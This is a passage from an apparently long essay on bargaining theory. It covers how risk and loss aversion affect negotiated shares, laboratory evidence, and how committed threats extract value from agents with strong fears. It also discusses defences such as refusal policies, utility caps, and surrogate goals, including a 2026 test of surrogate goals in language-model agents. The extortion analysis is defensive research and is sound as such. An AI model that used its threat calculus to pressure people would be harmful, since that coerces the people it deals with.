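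Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, builds a model directly on this trade-off. Each side chooses how tough to be. Toughness wins a larger share but makes a breakdown more likely. In his simplest example, a side's share is its own toughness divided by the total, and the chance of breakdown is the total divided by 12. Two risk-neutral players each choose a toughness of 3, so they agree on an even split but fail to reach it half the time. (Rasmusen also gives versions in which breakdowns are rare.)

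If A has square-root utility instead, the same formulas imply that she gets 41 percent of the prize when they agree, and that the talks fail only 41 percent of the time. A's caution makes the negotiation less wasteful, but only B benefits. Counting failures as zero, B's average winnings rise from 25 percent of the prize to 34 percent, while A's fall slightly, from 25 percent to 24 percent.

### Taking turns to make offers

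The Nash solution does not specify who proposes what. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, the two sides take turns proposing a division, and each refusal carries a penalty. In one version, the penalty is a fixed chance that the talks collapse and both sides get nothing.

Let that chance be 10 percent, and let A have square-root utility. Each side offers the other just enough to make refusing pointless. If x is A's share when she makes the proposal and y is her share when B does, then

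100 − x = 0.9 × (100 − y)

√y = 0.9 × √x

A gets 36.9 if she goes first and 29.9 if B does. With a 1 percent chance of collapse, the figures are 33.7 and 33.0. Both approach the Nash share of 33.3 as the chance approaches zero.

In Rubinstein's original version, refusing an offer delays agreement. Risk aversion can matter there only if it also changes how impatient a player is. Suppose B values a sum 10 percent less for each round of delay, so 90 units now are as good as 100 in the next round. If A applies the same discount to the square root of the money, she will take 81 now instead of 100 in the next round. That makes her more impatient than B about money, and the two equations above apply again. But if she discounts the money first and then takes the square root, she needs 90 now to match 100 in the next round, as B does, and she bargains exactly like a risk-neutral person. Osborne notes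 in *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model* that a change in risk aversion has no effect in Rubinstein's model if it does not change a player's preferences among sure outcomes.

Predicting whether a cautious negotiator will do badly requires knowing what she loses by saying no. Her caution is a weakness if the other side might walk away for good, but it may not matter if they will soon return to negotiate.

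### When the deal is riskier than no deal

So far, the gains from agreement have been certain, and the only risk has been failing to agree. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) considers agreements that might leave someone worse off than no agreement. A more risk-averse party needs better terms to accept such an agreement, which can raise what she gets.

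For example, suppose A and B both want an indivisible prize worth 100 to either of them. They can agree only on each one's chance of getting it. If they fail to agree, A gets a sure 25 from elsewhere and B gets nothing. With square-root utility, the prize has a utility of 10 for A and the sure 25 has a utility of 5, so A's gain from a chance q of winning is 10q − 5. B's gain is 100(1 − q). The product of these gains is largest at q = 0.75. The table compares this with two simpler cases.

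| What A and B bargain over | A gets without a deal | Risk-neutral A's share | Square-root A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units they can divide | 0 | 50 units | 33.3 units |
| Chances of a prize of 100 | 0 | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| Chances of a prize of 100 | 25 for certain | 62.5 percent | 75 percent |

In the middle row, A's risk aversion has no effect because she ends up with either the prize or nothing, and no deal also leaves her with nothing. In the last row, it helps her because signing puts at risk the 25 she could have kept.

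The cautious A's better terms mostly compensate her for bearing risk. A risk-neutral A would settle for a 25 percent chance of winning, so a 62.5 percent chance puts her 37.5 points above her minimum. The cautious A needs at least 50 percent, so a 75 percent chance puts her only 25 points above hers. Her caution could also prevent a deal. If B could get a sure 60 elsewhere, he would want at least a 60 percent chance of the prize. A risk-neutral A could accept the remaining 40 percent, but the cautious A would refuse it.

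### Caution about chances instead of money

All these results assume expected utility theory. Volij and Winter reworked the bargaining problem for people who weight probabilities instead of amounts of money, as in Yaari's dual theory, and got different results.

If both sides are risk-averse in Yaari's sense, the Nash solution splits a sure prize evenly, no matter how cautious either side is. Neither side wants to gamble, so they choose among sure divisions, and each values a sure amount in proportion to its size.

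Volij and Winter think this is as it should be. In the standard result, A gets 16.7 fewer units because she dislikes gambles, even though the final division involves no gamble. Roth had explained this by what he called strategic risk, in which neither side knows what the other will do, so each fears that the talks will fail. Volij and Winter object that Nash's model includes no probability that talks will fail. That seems a fair criticism of the model, but it hardly weakens Roth's explanation, since real talks do fail.

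If both sides like gambling, the usual result reverses and caution helps a bargainer. Both would rather draw lots for the whole prize than divide it, so they bargain over the odds. Suppose A treats a chance p as if it were √p, while B treats chances as they are. The Nash solution then maximises √p × (1 − p), which gives A a one-third chance of winning. This is the earlier calculation with chances in place of units. A's chance would rise if she became more cautious, reaching one half if she stopped liking gambles.

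But the usual result returns when talks can collapse at random. If each refusal carries a fixed risk of collapse, a person who treats a chance p as p², like Bob in the bus ticket example, behaves just like someone with square-root utility. Against a risk-neutral opponent, her share approaches a third as that risk becomes small. In the game where refusing only causes delay, she and an equally patient opponent split the prize almost evenly. According to Volij and Winter, Safra and Zilcha had already found that risk aversion can help or hurt a bargainer under a broader family of theories outside expected utility.

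### Waiting for the other side to give in

In the models so far, each side knows how cautious the other is. In Osborne's model, each knows only how common the various attitudes to risk are among possible opponents. Two people can produce a steady income together once they agree on how to share it. Both demand the same share, which is more than half, and after that each can only wait or give in. They lose the income they could have earned while waiting.

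People who are more risk-averse give in earlier. Whether their opponents benefit depends on where those opponents come from. If everyone belongs to a single population and is paired at random, then when some people become more risk-averse, the bolder people they might meet benefit. If the two sides come from separate groups, such as landlords and tenants, the landlords end up worse off when the tenants become more risk-averse.

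This odd result arises because each group's behaviour depends on the other's. In equilibrium, people concede at a rate that leaves the other side just willing to keep waiting. Waiting is a gamble, and cautious people need better odds to take it. With utility functions of the kind Osborne uses, and demands of 80 percent on each side, moving from risk neutrality to square-root utility means that a person's opponents must concede 50 percent faster. In a single population, everyone then faces opponents who concede sooner. With landlords and tenants, the landlords must concede sooner to keep the more cautious tenants waiting.

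Osborne also lets people choose their opening demands in a simple version of the model with two types of people and two possible demands. The bolder people can then gain by seeming more cautious than they are, whereas in the standard theory people gain by seeming less cautious.

The model is very simplified, since nobody can offer a compromise, and some delay occurs even when everyone is identical. Still, it shows that facing a cautious opponent isn't always an advantage.

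### Which fears matter

A person may be cautious about some gambles and relaxed about others. She might insist on a fixed salary, for instance, yet be willing to walk out of a job interview. Rausser and Simon argue that this distinction matters a great deal in bargaining, and that the standard result is fragile because it compares people who differ in the same direction on every gamble.

Return to the sure prize of 100, with nothing for either side if they fail to agree. With square-root utility, A gets 33.3. Now change her attitude only to the worst outcomes. Among gambles where every outcome is at least 10 units, she chooses exactly as before, but she is risk-neutral among outcomes below 10. Her utility function becomes

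u(x) = x/(2√10), if x is below 10

u(x) = √x − √10/2, if x is at least 10

and her Nash share rises to 40. She could now become slightly more cautious than she originally was about every gamble above 10, and would still get more than 33.3.

Rausser and Simon prove that for any bargainer and any small cut-off above the breakdown outcome, however close to it, there is someone who is more averse to every gamble above the cut-off and yet is a tougher opponent for everybody. The result fails only when the comparison includes breakdown itself.

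A's share depends on her attitude to risks between having no deal and getting that share. Suppose she would get 50 under the Nash solution and 0 without a deal. If she becomes more averse to risks between 0 and 50, her share must fall. Her attitude to a gamble between 60 and 90 makes no difference. A cautious investor may therefore negotiate hard if she can accept having no deal, while someone who bets freely on the stock market may concede a lot if she can't accept that.

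### Where losses begin

One might expect loss aversion to weaken a bargainer in the same way. Whether it does depends on where her reference point is.

Suppose A counts losses double (λ = 2) and is otherwise linear in money, while B is risk-neutral and has no loss aversion. Breakdown again gives both of them nothing. A's gain over breakdown from a share x is

λx, if x is at most R

x + (λ − 1)R, if x is above R

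where R is her reference point. Multiplying this gain by 100 − x and finding the maximum gives the following shares.

| A's reference point R | A's share in the Nash solution |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 20 | 40 |
| 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 40 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 50 |

With a reference point of 0, A has nothing to lose, so loss aversion has no effect. With a reference point of 50 or more, every share up to 50 is at or below it, so loss aversion multiplies the value of each unit she might gain by λ. This scaling doesn't change the Nash solution, just as the foundation director's claim to care a thousand times more didn't. A does worst when her reference point is between 0 and 50, because she fears a breakdown as a loss but values units beyond her reference point only at the ordinary rate. Her share can fall as low as 100/(1 + λ), which is about 34 at the meta-analysis average of 1.955.

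In this model, high hopes therefore don't reduce A's share of the gains, but moderate hopes can reduce it substantially. In practice, high hopes might make her hold out too long, like the plaintiff in the earlier lawsuit, but linear loss aversion doesn't produce that effect.

Reference points may also change with expectations. Peters reports a result by Shalev: if both sides take the Nash outcome as their reference point, linear loss aversion leaves that outcome unchanged. The table's row for 50 is an example, but the table also shows other self-fulfilling expectations. If A expects 40, she gets 40, and the same is true of any expectation between 33.3 and 50. Someone who persuades a loss-averse negotiator to expect less may therefore be able to give her less.

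Peters also gives an example in which the reference point is the even split but the outcome still changes. Of 100 units to be divided, one bargainer counts shares from 25 upwards at face value, but each unit short of 25 counts five times as much. The Nash solution cuts his share from 50 to 25, the smallest share that avoids this extra weight. This fits Rausser and Simon's argument that fear of the worst outcomes matters most. However, Peters proves that the division stays the same if the extra weight on losses makes breakdown worse for both sides in the same proportion.

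### Bargaining in the laboratory

Experiments offer some support for the theory, but the effects of risk aversion are modest and people's ideas about fairness often swamp them.

*Laboratory Experimentation in Economics* (Roth, 1986) describes a way to remove the effect of risk aversion from bargaining. Two people divide 100 lottery tickets, each giving its holder a 1 percent chance of a fixed prize. If they don't agree in time, neither gets anything. Each person can only win the prize or get nothing, so attitudes to risk should have no effect, as in the middle row of the table on risky deals. The Nash solution gives each person 50 tickets, whatever the prizes are worth.

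When neither player knew the other's prize, most agreements were close to 50 tickets each. In one experiment with prizes of $20 and $5, a second cluster of agreements appeared when the $5 player knew both prizes. These agreements gave about 20 tickets to the $20 player and 80 to the $5 player, which made their expected winnings equal. The players apparently favored whichever idea of equality they could defend. Such claims could also prevent a deal. Failure was most common, at a third of pairs, when the $5 player knew both prizes but didn't know that the $20 player hadn't been told about the $5 prize. The $5 player could then mistake honest doubt about that prize for a bargaining ploy.

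To test the effect of risk aversion, Roth and his colleagues directly measured people's willingness to take risks. The three experiments in *Risk Aversion in Bargaining* (Murnigham, Roth and Schoumaker 1985; journal version 1988) gave the theory modest support, but for the sums at stake, focal points such as the equal splits above had a larger effect than risk aversion.

*Bargaining with a Residual Claimant* (Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl, 2014) gives a better idea of the size of the effect. In the main experiment, 48 students in Maastricht bargained in pairs over a sum that averaged €20. One student in each pair would receive a fixed payment, and the other, the residual claimant, would receive whatever was left once the actual sum was known. Each pair had four minutes to exchange offers, and both students got nothing if they failed to agree. The sum was always €20 in the safest version, and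 either €12 or €28 with equal probability in the riskiest. Afterwards, the students chose among lotteries so that the researchers could estimate each student's risk aversion.

As the theory predicts, more risk-averse students got worse terms in both roles. Recipients of the fixed payment with roughly square-root utility agreed to about €1 less on average than risk-neutral ones. For residual claimants, the same difference in risk aversion cost about 50 cents. Both effects are smaller than the €3.33 that the formula at the start predicts a square-root bargainer would lose when dividing a certain €20 with a risk-neutral one. When the €20 was certain, nearly everyone who reached an agreement split it evenly.

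The residual claimants also received compensation for taking the risk. The average agreed payment to the other side fell from €10.16 when the sum was certain to €8.80 when it was riskiest. This isn't Roth and Rothblum's effect, because even €12 was enough to cover a typical payment, so no deal was still the worst outcome. In this experiment, residual claimants got better terms for being exposed to risk, even though being averse to it worsened their terms.

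The compensation came with more failures to agree, which rose from 4 percent of pairs when the sum was certain to 19 percent in the riskiest version. Allowing for these failures, a residual claimant's average earnings fell from about €9.40 to €9.10, before counting the discomfort of the risk. Disagreement about fairness probably caused some of the failures. Asked what a neutral arbitrator would award in the riskiest version, students who received the fixed payment said €9.58 on average, while the residual claimants said €8.06.

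The theory that Embrey and colleagues were testing also predicts that the more risk-averse residual claimants should gain most from exposure to risk, because the risk makes an extra euro more valuable to them and they hold out for it. In the experiment, however, the less risk-averse claimants who reached an agreement gained the equivalent of about 60 cents from having a risky sum to divide, while the more risk-averse ones showed no clear gain. Perhaps their opponents, who couldn't tell how risk-averse each claimant was, paid everyone the compensation that an average person would want. In a follow-up experiment, residual claimants could choose which sum to bargain over, and they chose the safer one about two-thirds of the time.

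### What a large k does to the division

A founder with a large k may still be risk-neutral about suffering, in which case the theorem of Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler doesn't apply to her. If only suffering is at stake, k also has no effect on the Nash solution. For example, if two charities are dividing a grant that both would spend on preventing suffering, raising one charity's k from 10 to 1,000 doesn't change its share.

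Real partners may care how much each side stands to gain. In Roth's experiments, the player with the larger prize often accepted fewer lottery tickets once the other player knew the prize was larger. Similarly, if a charity says it can do a thousand times more good with each dollar than its partner can, the partner might reply that the charity can manage with fewer dollars. This is only an analogy, since the experiments used small cash prizes.

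If an agent subtracts bad from good and multiplies the total by k only when it is negative, her k acts like loss aversion with a reference point at zero. Suppose a failed negotiation would leave her at −20, and each of the 100 units at stake would raise her total by one. Against a risk-neutral partner with k = 1, she gets 40 units if her k is 2 and 30 if it is 3. If her k is 4 or more, she gets 20, which brings her exactly to zero, and her partner gets the other 80. But if even all 100 units would leave her below zero, k multiplies every possible outcome and she gets 50.

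A large k can also change how much an agent pays for a concession. In the earlier project with optional safeguards, the payments from B to A that both would accept ranged from 1.55 to 92.5 units when B's k was 100, and from −45.9 to 945 when it was 1,000. If both sides value each unit paid at 1, the Nash solution is the midpoint of the range. B therefore pays about 47 units with k = 100 and about 450 with k = 1,000, if it has that much to give. Neither side is risk-averse. B pays more because a larger k gives each unit of good less weight relative to the suffering B wants to prevent.

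The answer changes if B pays from a budget it would otherwise spend on preventing suffering. Suppose each unit of that budget prevents 0.01 units of suffering. With k = 100, B loses 1 unit of value for each unit it gives up, as before, and it still pays 47. With k = 1,000, it loses 10, so the most it would pay drops from 945 to 94.5, and the Nash payment is about 24. The most B would pay is then nearly the same as with k = 100, but A's position is weaker because B would now cancel the project if it won control.

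## Threats against an agent that fears one outcome most

In the previous section, neither side could change what would happen if the talks failed. A side that can change it may promise to make failure worse for the other and then ask for better terms. An agent that fears one outcome far more than any other is an obvious target, because a threatener can concentrate on that outcome. (Examples without a named source are again invented.)

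### Threats and offers

Suppose two factory owners each ask a foundation for 10 units of money to prevent one unit of suffering. The first owner's factory already causes the suffering, because cleaner methods would cost him 5 units of income. The second owner would have to spend 1 unit to cause it, and his only reason to do so is that the foundation might pay him not to. The first owner is making an offer and the second a threat, because only the first would cause the suffering if nobody were willing to pay him.

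In both cases the foundation pays 10 units and avoids one unit of suffering. The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* likewise treats extortion as having the same basic payoffs as ordinary bargaining but different side effects. Giving in to extortion encourages other people to try it, whereas a successful trade encourages others to propose trades. Giving in to a demand for $10,000 may therefore cost the target much more than that.

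The distinction between offers and threats is not always clear. If someone starts polluting in the hope that a charity will pay him to stop, his offer to stop has become a threat.

### Choosing what happens if the talks fail

*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended Nash's theory of bargaining to situations where threats matter. *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) describes his model as having two stages. Each side first declares what it will do if there is no deal, and these declarations together set the disagreement point. The sides then choose the best outcome available and share the gains over that point.

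The shares are easy to calculate when value is transferable, meaning that the sides can pass it to each other unit for unit. Let s be the total value of the best agreement, and let d₁ and d₂ be the payoffs if both sides carry out their threats. Each side gets its disagreement payoff plus half of the gain, so side 1 receives

d₁ + ½(s − d₁ − d₂) = ½(s + d₁ − d₂)

and side 2 receives the rest. Only the difference between d₁ and d₂ affects the division. A side therefore benefits from committing to an act that would cost it 1 unit whenever that act would cost the other side more than 1.

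In Kohlberg and Neyman's example, player 1 chooses a row and player 2 chooses a column. Player 1's payoff comes first in each pair of numbers.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | −1, −2 |
| Bottom | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |

The players can get at most 3 in total, and each can guarantee an average of 0 without the other's help. But player 1 can threaten to play Top, which would leave him one unit ahead of player 2 whichever column she chose. The Nash solution therefore gives player 1 a payoff of 2 and player 2 a payoff of 1.

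Suppose two sides can share a prize of 100 units, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Side 1 can commit to harming side 2 if the talks fail, though it would lose 1 unit by doing so. The result depends on how bad side 2 considers the harm.

| Side 2's valuation of the harm | d₁ | d₂ | Side 1 gets | Side 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 50 | 50 |
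| 100 | −1 | −100 | 99.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | −1 | −1,000 | 549.5 | −449.5 |

In the last row, side 2 gives up the whole prize and hands over another 449.5 units of its own, if it has them. Nobody carries out a threat in any of these cases.

A strong fear puts an agent at a disadvantage here because it increases the weight of the harm without changing the value of each unit of the prize. The foundation director's claim to care a thousand times more about her grant does not create this imbalance.

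As in the project with safeguards, an agent loses less from having a large k if it pays from a budget for preventing suffering. If that budget prevents one unit of suffering for every 100 units of money, side 2 should never pay more than 100 to stop side 1 from causing one more unit of suffering, whether side 2's k is 1,000 or a million. If preventing a unit of suffering cost only 5 units of money, the threat would raise side 1's share from 50 to just 52. The limit disappears if side 1 can threaten a harm that side 2 doesn't regard as interchangeable with any other, such as the torture of a particular person.

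The threatener also has a reason to become better at causing harm. If he finds a way to inflict a loss of 300 on side 2 instead of 100, while still losing only 1 unit himself, his payoff rises by 100 even though he never carries out the threat. Side 2 has a reason to hide how much it cares about the harm, whereas an agent in the project with safeguards could gain by exaggerating its k.

### What the calculation assumes

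The threatener's commitment must be binding. Once the talks have failed, he would lose 1 unit and gain nothing by causing the harm, so side 2 could ignore a nonbinding threat. Hart and Mas-Colell (2010), in *Bargaining and Cooperation in Strategic Form Games*, call commitment to threats a key feature of their bargaining model, which was inspired by Nash's.

Both sides must also know each other's payoffs. Suppose the threatener thinks the harm would reduce his target's payoff by 1,000 when it would really reduce it by 100, and there is no prize to share. By the formula, he should demand 499.5, but the target would rather suffer the harm than give up that much. If the threatener has committed himself to the threat, he carries it out and both lose. An *executed threat*, a threatened harm that is carried out because the target didn't give in, never occurs in Nash's model, because it requires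 a mistake or something else the model leaves out.

Finally, the agents must be able to transfer value to each other. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) shows that when two well-informed players can do this, the main theories of bargaining with threats give the same answer, but otherwise they can disagree. Kalai and Kalai offer their own version mainly to arbitrators, not as a description of how people behave, so a figure like 99.5 is more an indication of direction than a forecast.

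An agent with a lexical view, who puts preventing one kind of harm above everything else, would hand over all she has in response to a credible threat of that harm, unless she expected paying to lead to just as much of it. Paying might do so if the threatener used the money to cause such harm, or if she had intended to spend it on prevention.

### What executed threats could cost

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill see moral trade as a reason for optimism about the long-term future, but threats are their main reservation. In their example, Bob cares about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he doesn't value. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her.

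A footnote in the collected edition of MacAskill's *Better Futures* essays (2025) gives an example in which executed threats take up 1 percent of all resources, and the threateners use those resources to do as much harm as possible. If a unit of resources can do as much bad as good, the future loses 2 percentage points of its value, one because those resources do no good and one because they do harm. If bads weigh 100 times as much as goods, the future's total value is negative (99 − 100 = −1).

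More generally, the value of the future falls to zero when the share of resources spent carrying out threats reaches 1/(1 + k). That is half of all resources for k = 1, about 9 percent for k = 10 and about 0.1 percent for k = 1,000. After allowing for moral uncertainty, MacAskill estimates that bads should get roughly 4 to 10 times the weight of goods. With those weights, spending 1 percent of resources on carrying out threats would reduce the future's value by 5 to 11 percent.

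Bad outcomes can also matter most to people who don't give them extra weight in principle. Causing something terrible may take fewer resources than creating enough good to make up for it. Or a person's view may cap how much good counts without capping the bad. Suppose a future contains 10,000 units of good and 200 of bad, and a view caps value at 100. If the view subtracts the bad before applying the cap, the future scores 100, the maximum. If it caps only the good, the future scores 100 − 200 = −100.

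Moorhouse and MacAskill consider what each type of view implies if executed threats take up a small but meaningful share of resources. They call a future *mostly great* if it has at least half the value of the best future that humanity could feasibly achieve.

| Type of view | Outlook with executed threats |
|---|---|
| Value has a ceiling, bads are subtracted first and don't weigh very heavily | Mostly-great future likely |
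| Value has a ceiling, bads are subtracted first and weigh heavily | Mostly-great future unlikely |
| Goods and bads have separate limits, and the limit on bads is at least as large | Zero value at best |
| Goods have a limit, and bads have none or a far larger one | Probably worse than nothing |
| No ceiling, bads don't weigh heavily | Uncertain, and it helps if the view can share resources with others |
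| No ceiling, bads weigh heavily | Mostly-great future unlikely |

They think that without threats, only views that are linear in resources would fail to reach a mostly-great future through trade. They conclude that preventing such threats deserves serious effort, even if it requires sacrifices.

The whole table depends on the assumption that people will carry out a meaningful number of threats, and Moorhouse and MacAskill don't estimate how likely that is. They say they haven't looked deeply into threats and that little public research exists, partly because spreading knowledge of the subject might make threats more common. In Nash's model, people would carry out no threats. In practice, the number would depend on how often threateners and targets misjudge each other, which is hard to predict. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to make contracts much easier to enforce, which would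 help moral trade, but the same technology could also let people bind themselves to threats.

Even if nobody ever carried out a threat, extortion could transfer resources from scrupulous people to unscrupulous ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that people with the correct moral view would be less willing to threaten others, and so could lose most of what they had.

### Refusing to pay

The simplest defence is a policy of never giving in. Suppose there is no prize to share (s = 0), and a threatener demands 49.5 units from a charity founder, which is the payment Nash's formula gives. In return, he will refrain from a harm that she values at −100 and that would leave him 1 unit worse off. If he knows she will refuse, he has no reason to make the threat.

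If he doesn't know, or has already bound himself, her refusal is a gamble. On average, refusing turns out better than giving in if the chance that he will carry out the threat is below 49.5 percent. If she values the harm at −1,000 and the demand is the same, that chance has to be below about 5 percent. So the targets who most need a reputation for refusing would find it hardest to keep refusing when a threat seems real.

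Occasional refusals won't deter him, because he gains 49.5 each time a target pays and loses only 1 each time he carries out a threat. Threats stay profitable unless his targets refuse more than 98 percent of the time. He might even welcome a refusal. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* considers an extortionist with twenty targets who punishes the one who resists to deter the other nineteen from doing the same. With the figures above, he would lose 1 unit by punishing that target and protect about 940 units of income from the others.

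Threateners also lose out when people adopt a policy of refusal, and they may retaliate. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann warns that they might punish people who adopt such policies to discourage others, and that the punishment would target whatever those people really care about. He doesn't rule the policy out, but would prefer people to adopt a less provocative defence first.

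### Capping the fear and banning the threat

Baumann mentions another defence, proposed by Stuart Armstrong, which is meant to reduce the size of threats. It cuts off an agent's utility function at a certain level, so that no outcome counts as worse than that. If the founder appointed a negotiator who treated every harm worse than −20 as −20, the threatener could get only 9.5 units from the negotiator instead of 49.5.

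This protects the founder's money better than it protects anyone from harm, because the harm is still as bad as she thought if the threatener goes ahead. The negotiator would also treat a harm of 20 and one of 1,000 as equally bad, so he would be a poor choice to deal with any danger other than a threat. A ceiling on utility, like the one in Thornley and MacAskill's proposal for risk-averse AIs, doesn't give the same protection, because it limits the value of good outcomes and threats rely on bad ones.

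A ban would deter threats by penalizing the threatener. If the law punishes him only when he carries out the harm, the expected penalty must be at least 99 units to make the threat worthless, because he would then lose as much as the target, 100 units, by carrying it out. If the target values the harm at −1,000, the penalty must be at least 999. A fine for making the threat, which he would have to pay even if she gave in, only needs to exceed his profit, which is 49.5 in the first case.

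Even a partial penalty can make a threat less valuable. Kohlberg and Neyman consider a regulator whose approval many people need before they can produce anything. The regulator's power to refuse is worth 25 percent of everyone's output. If the expected punishment for refusing without a valid reason is a fraction c of the lost output, that value is multiplied by (1 − c)². When c is one half, it falls from 25 percent to about 6 percent.

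Legal systems already prohibit blackmail and many kinds of threat, and recognise that people can sign contracts under duress, according to the footnotes in MacAskill's collection. But the bar is usually high, and many harmful threats remain legal. For example, a man can legally ask a friend for money on the grounds that he will otherwise be sad, even if his sadness would distress her. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it may be very hard to draw the line objectively, and doubt that every group would accept a system that reliably prevented these threats.

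The example of the two factory owners shows that the line is hard to draw, because a court would have to find out what each owner would have done if the foundation had never been willing to pay. And someone who expects to profit from threats has no selfish reason to support a ban, unless he is also vulnerable to threats or the others pay him to agree.

### A surrogate goal, step by step

Baumann's own proposal is a way to make threats harmless, on the assumption that some people will make them. An agent adopts a *surrogate goal*, an extra aim meant to draw threats away from what the agent really cares about. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it in a blog post the following year, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on reducing suffering.

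In Baumann's deliberately absurd example, Alice fears being killed, so she adopts a strong wish to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical version. A business owner tells her AI agent to mind someone burning $100 as much as someone spending $100 on advertisements attacking her business. Someone who might have threatened to buy the advertisements can then threaten to burn the money instead.

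The founder could do the same by appointing an agent to negotiate for her and telling it to value the burning of 1 unit of the threatener's money at −100, the same as the real harm. She would then prove to potential threateners that the agent will follow this instruction. Burning the money costs the threatener as much as causing the harm, and the agent is just as likely to pay to prevent it.

| What happens | Threatener's payoff | Agent's score | Founder's own score |
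|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of the real harm, agent pays | 49.5 | −49.5 | −49.5 |
| Threat of the real harm, agent refuses, threatener carries it out | −1 | −100 | −100 |
| Threat to burn money, agent pays | 49.5 | −49.5 | −49.5 |
| Threat to burn money, agent refuses, threatener carries it out | −1 | −100 | 0 |

The threatener's payoffs are the same for both threats, so he has no reason to resist the change. The founder loses as much as before when her agent pays, but loses nothing when the agent refuses and the threat is carried out. If 10 percent of threats end in refusal and execution, the surrogate goal cuts her average loss per threat from 54.55 to 44.55. The reduction is larger if she fears the real harm more. If she values it at −1,000, and the demands and refusals stay the same, her average loss falls from 144.55 to 44.55.

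Surrogate goals don't stop people from extorting money from the founder, as Baumann says. Their appeal is that they don't provoke the threatener and don't require her to know how strong his position is. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a fixed payment to leave her alone, by contrast, would have to match what she expected to lose otherwise, which she may be unable to estimate.

The threatener in the table has no reason to prefer the harmless threat either. One remedy is to make the agent slightly less willing to pay when someone threatens the real harm. But this would change how the founder's agent responds to a real danger if a threatener ignored the surrogate goal, perhaps because he didn't understand it. A threatener might also make both threats at once to increase the pressure. Baumann suggests a surrogate goal without an upper limit, such as preventing ever larger spheres, so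 that anyone who wants to make a bigger threat can do so harmlessly.

The agent also mustn't take the new goal so seriously that it spends the founder's money stopping strangers from burning their own. Baumann suggests either choosing a goal of preventing something that almost never happens except when someone carries out a threat, or having the agent care about the goal only in response to a threat. The second remedy requires the agent to tell threats from offers, which is difficult, as the example of the factory owners showed.

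### Where surrogate goals break down

The threatener's beliefs about the agent matter more than the agent's actual goals. If he thinks the surrogate goal is a trick, he will threaten the real harm, and the founder will be no safer than before. Pretending to have a surrogate goal could deflect threats without the agent losing anything it cares about, but only until someone discovered the pretence. Even an agent with a genuine surrogate goal has a reason to hide it, because revealing it invites threats against something the agent now cares about. Baumann therefore recommends announcing the change before making it. He thinks AI systems might find this easier than people do, because a developer could build in the goal from the start and other systems might be able to verify it.

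The surrogate goal may also make threats more attractive. Killing people is illegal and making platinum spheres isn't, so some people who wouldn't threaten Alice's life might threaten her with a sphere. Suppose the threatener would lose 20 units by carrying out the real harm, because he might go to prison, but only 1 by burning money. He would then demand 40 under Nash's formula for refraining from the harm and 49.5 for not burning the money. If 10 percent of threats are carried out, the founder's average loss per threat is 46 without the surrogate goal and 44.55 with it. If the surrogate goal attracted even 4 percent more threats, adopting it would leave her worse off.

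She might try to choose an act that threateners would lose exactly as much by carrying out as the real harm, but she may not know which act that is. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models a threatener who knows more than his target about how much he would lose by carrying out each threat, for instance through damage to his reputation. Even if a surrogate matches the real harm for one threatener, another may lose less by carrying it out and so will make more threats, while a third may lose more and so will keep threatening the real harm. Prices also change, and a glut of platinum would make platinum spheres cheaper to produce.

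More problems arise when many people adopt surrogate goals. If Alice's relatives also want her to live but each has a different surrogate goal, a threat to make her sphere pressures only her, while a threat to kill her still pressures the whole family. Sharing one surrogate goal would solve that, but then a threat aimed at one relative might cost the others money too. Baumann thinks different people's surrogate goals should overlap as much as their real goals do, though he doesn't know how they could coordinate this.

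Baumann also discusses an objection by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently proposed something similar. The objection is that once an agent cares about spheres, it has a reason to protect that goal with another surrogate goal, or to get rid of it. Baumann replies that the agent could also care about keeping its new goals, or could follow a fixed policy of treating threats against spheres as serious without changing its values. The second answer seems simpler, though it still requires the agent to keep to the policy when paying to prevent a sphere from being made looks like a waste of money.

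Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether AI agents based on language models could follow such a policy. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly surrogate threat to burn money, and checked whether a model responded to both in the same way. Two methods worked much better than simply explaining surrogate goals in the prompt. One was to train the model further on examples. The other used three separate prompts, in which the model decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original. If the model saw the original, it might refuse to pay because it knew that burning money would hurt nobody.

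Further training and the three-prompt method matched the model's responses about equally well. The three-prompt method had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour, while prompting and training sometimes had strong unwanted ones. The training experiments used GPT-3.5, a model several generations old by 2026. The experiments tested only the target's half of the scheme, not whether threateners would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to threatening it.

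### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of what Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer called *safe Pareto improvements* in 2022. These are commitments that leave every side at least as well off no matter how the original conflict would have gone, so the sides can accept them without agreeing on who would have won.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with a version of Chicken, a game in which each of two players can dare or swerve. Each wants to dare while the other swerves, but both do terribly if both dare. Player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 a payoff of 0. She would never concede by default, because swerving is always better for her.

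The players sign a contract before the game. Each then privately writes down "dare" or "swerve", and the contract specifies the actions and payments for each pair of answers.

| What the players choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
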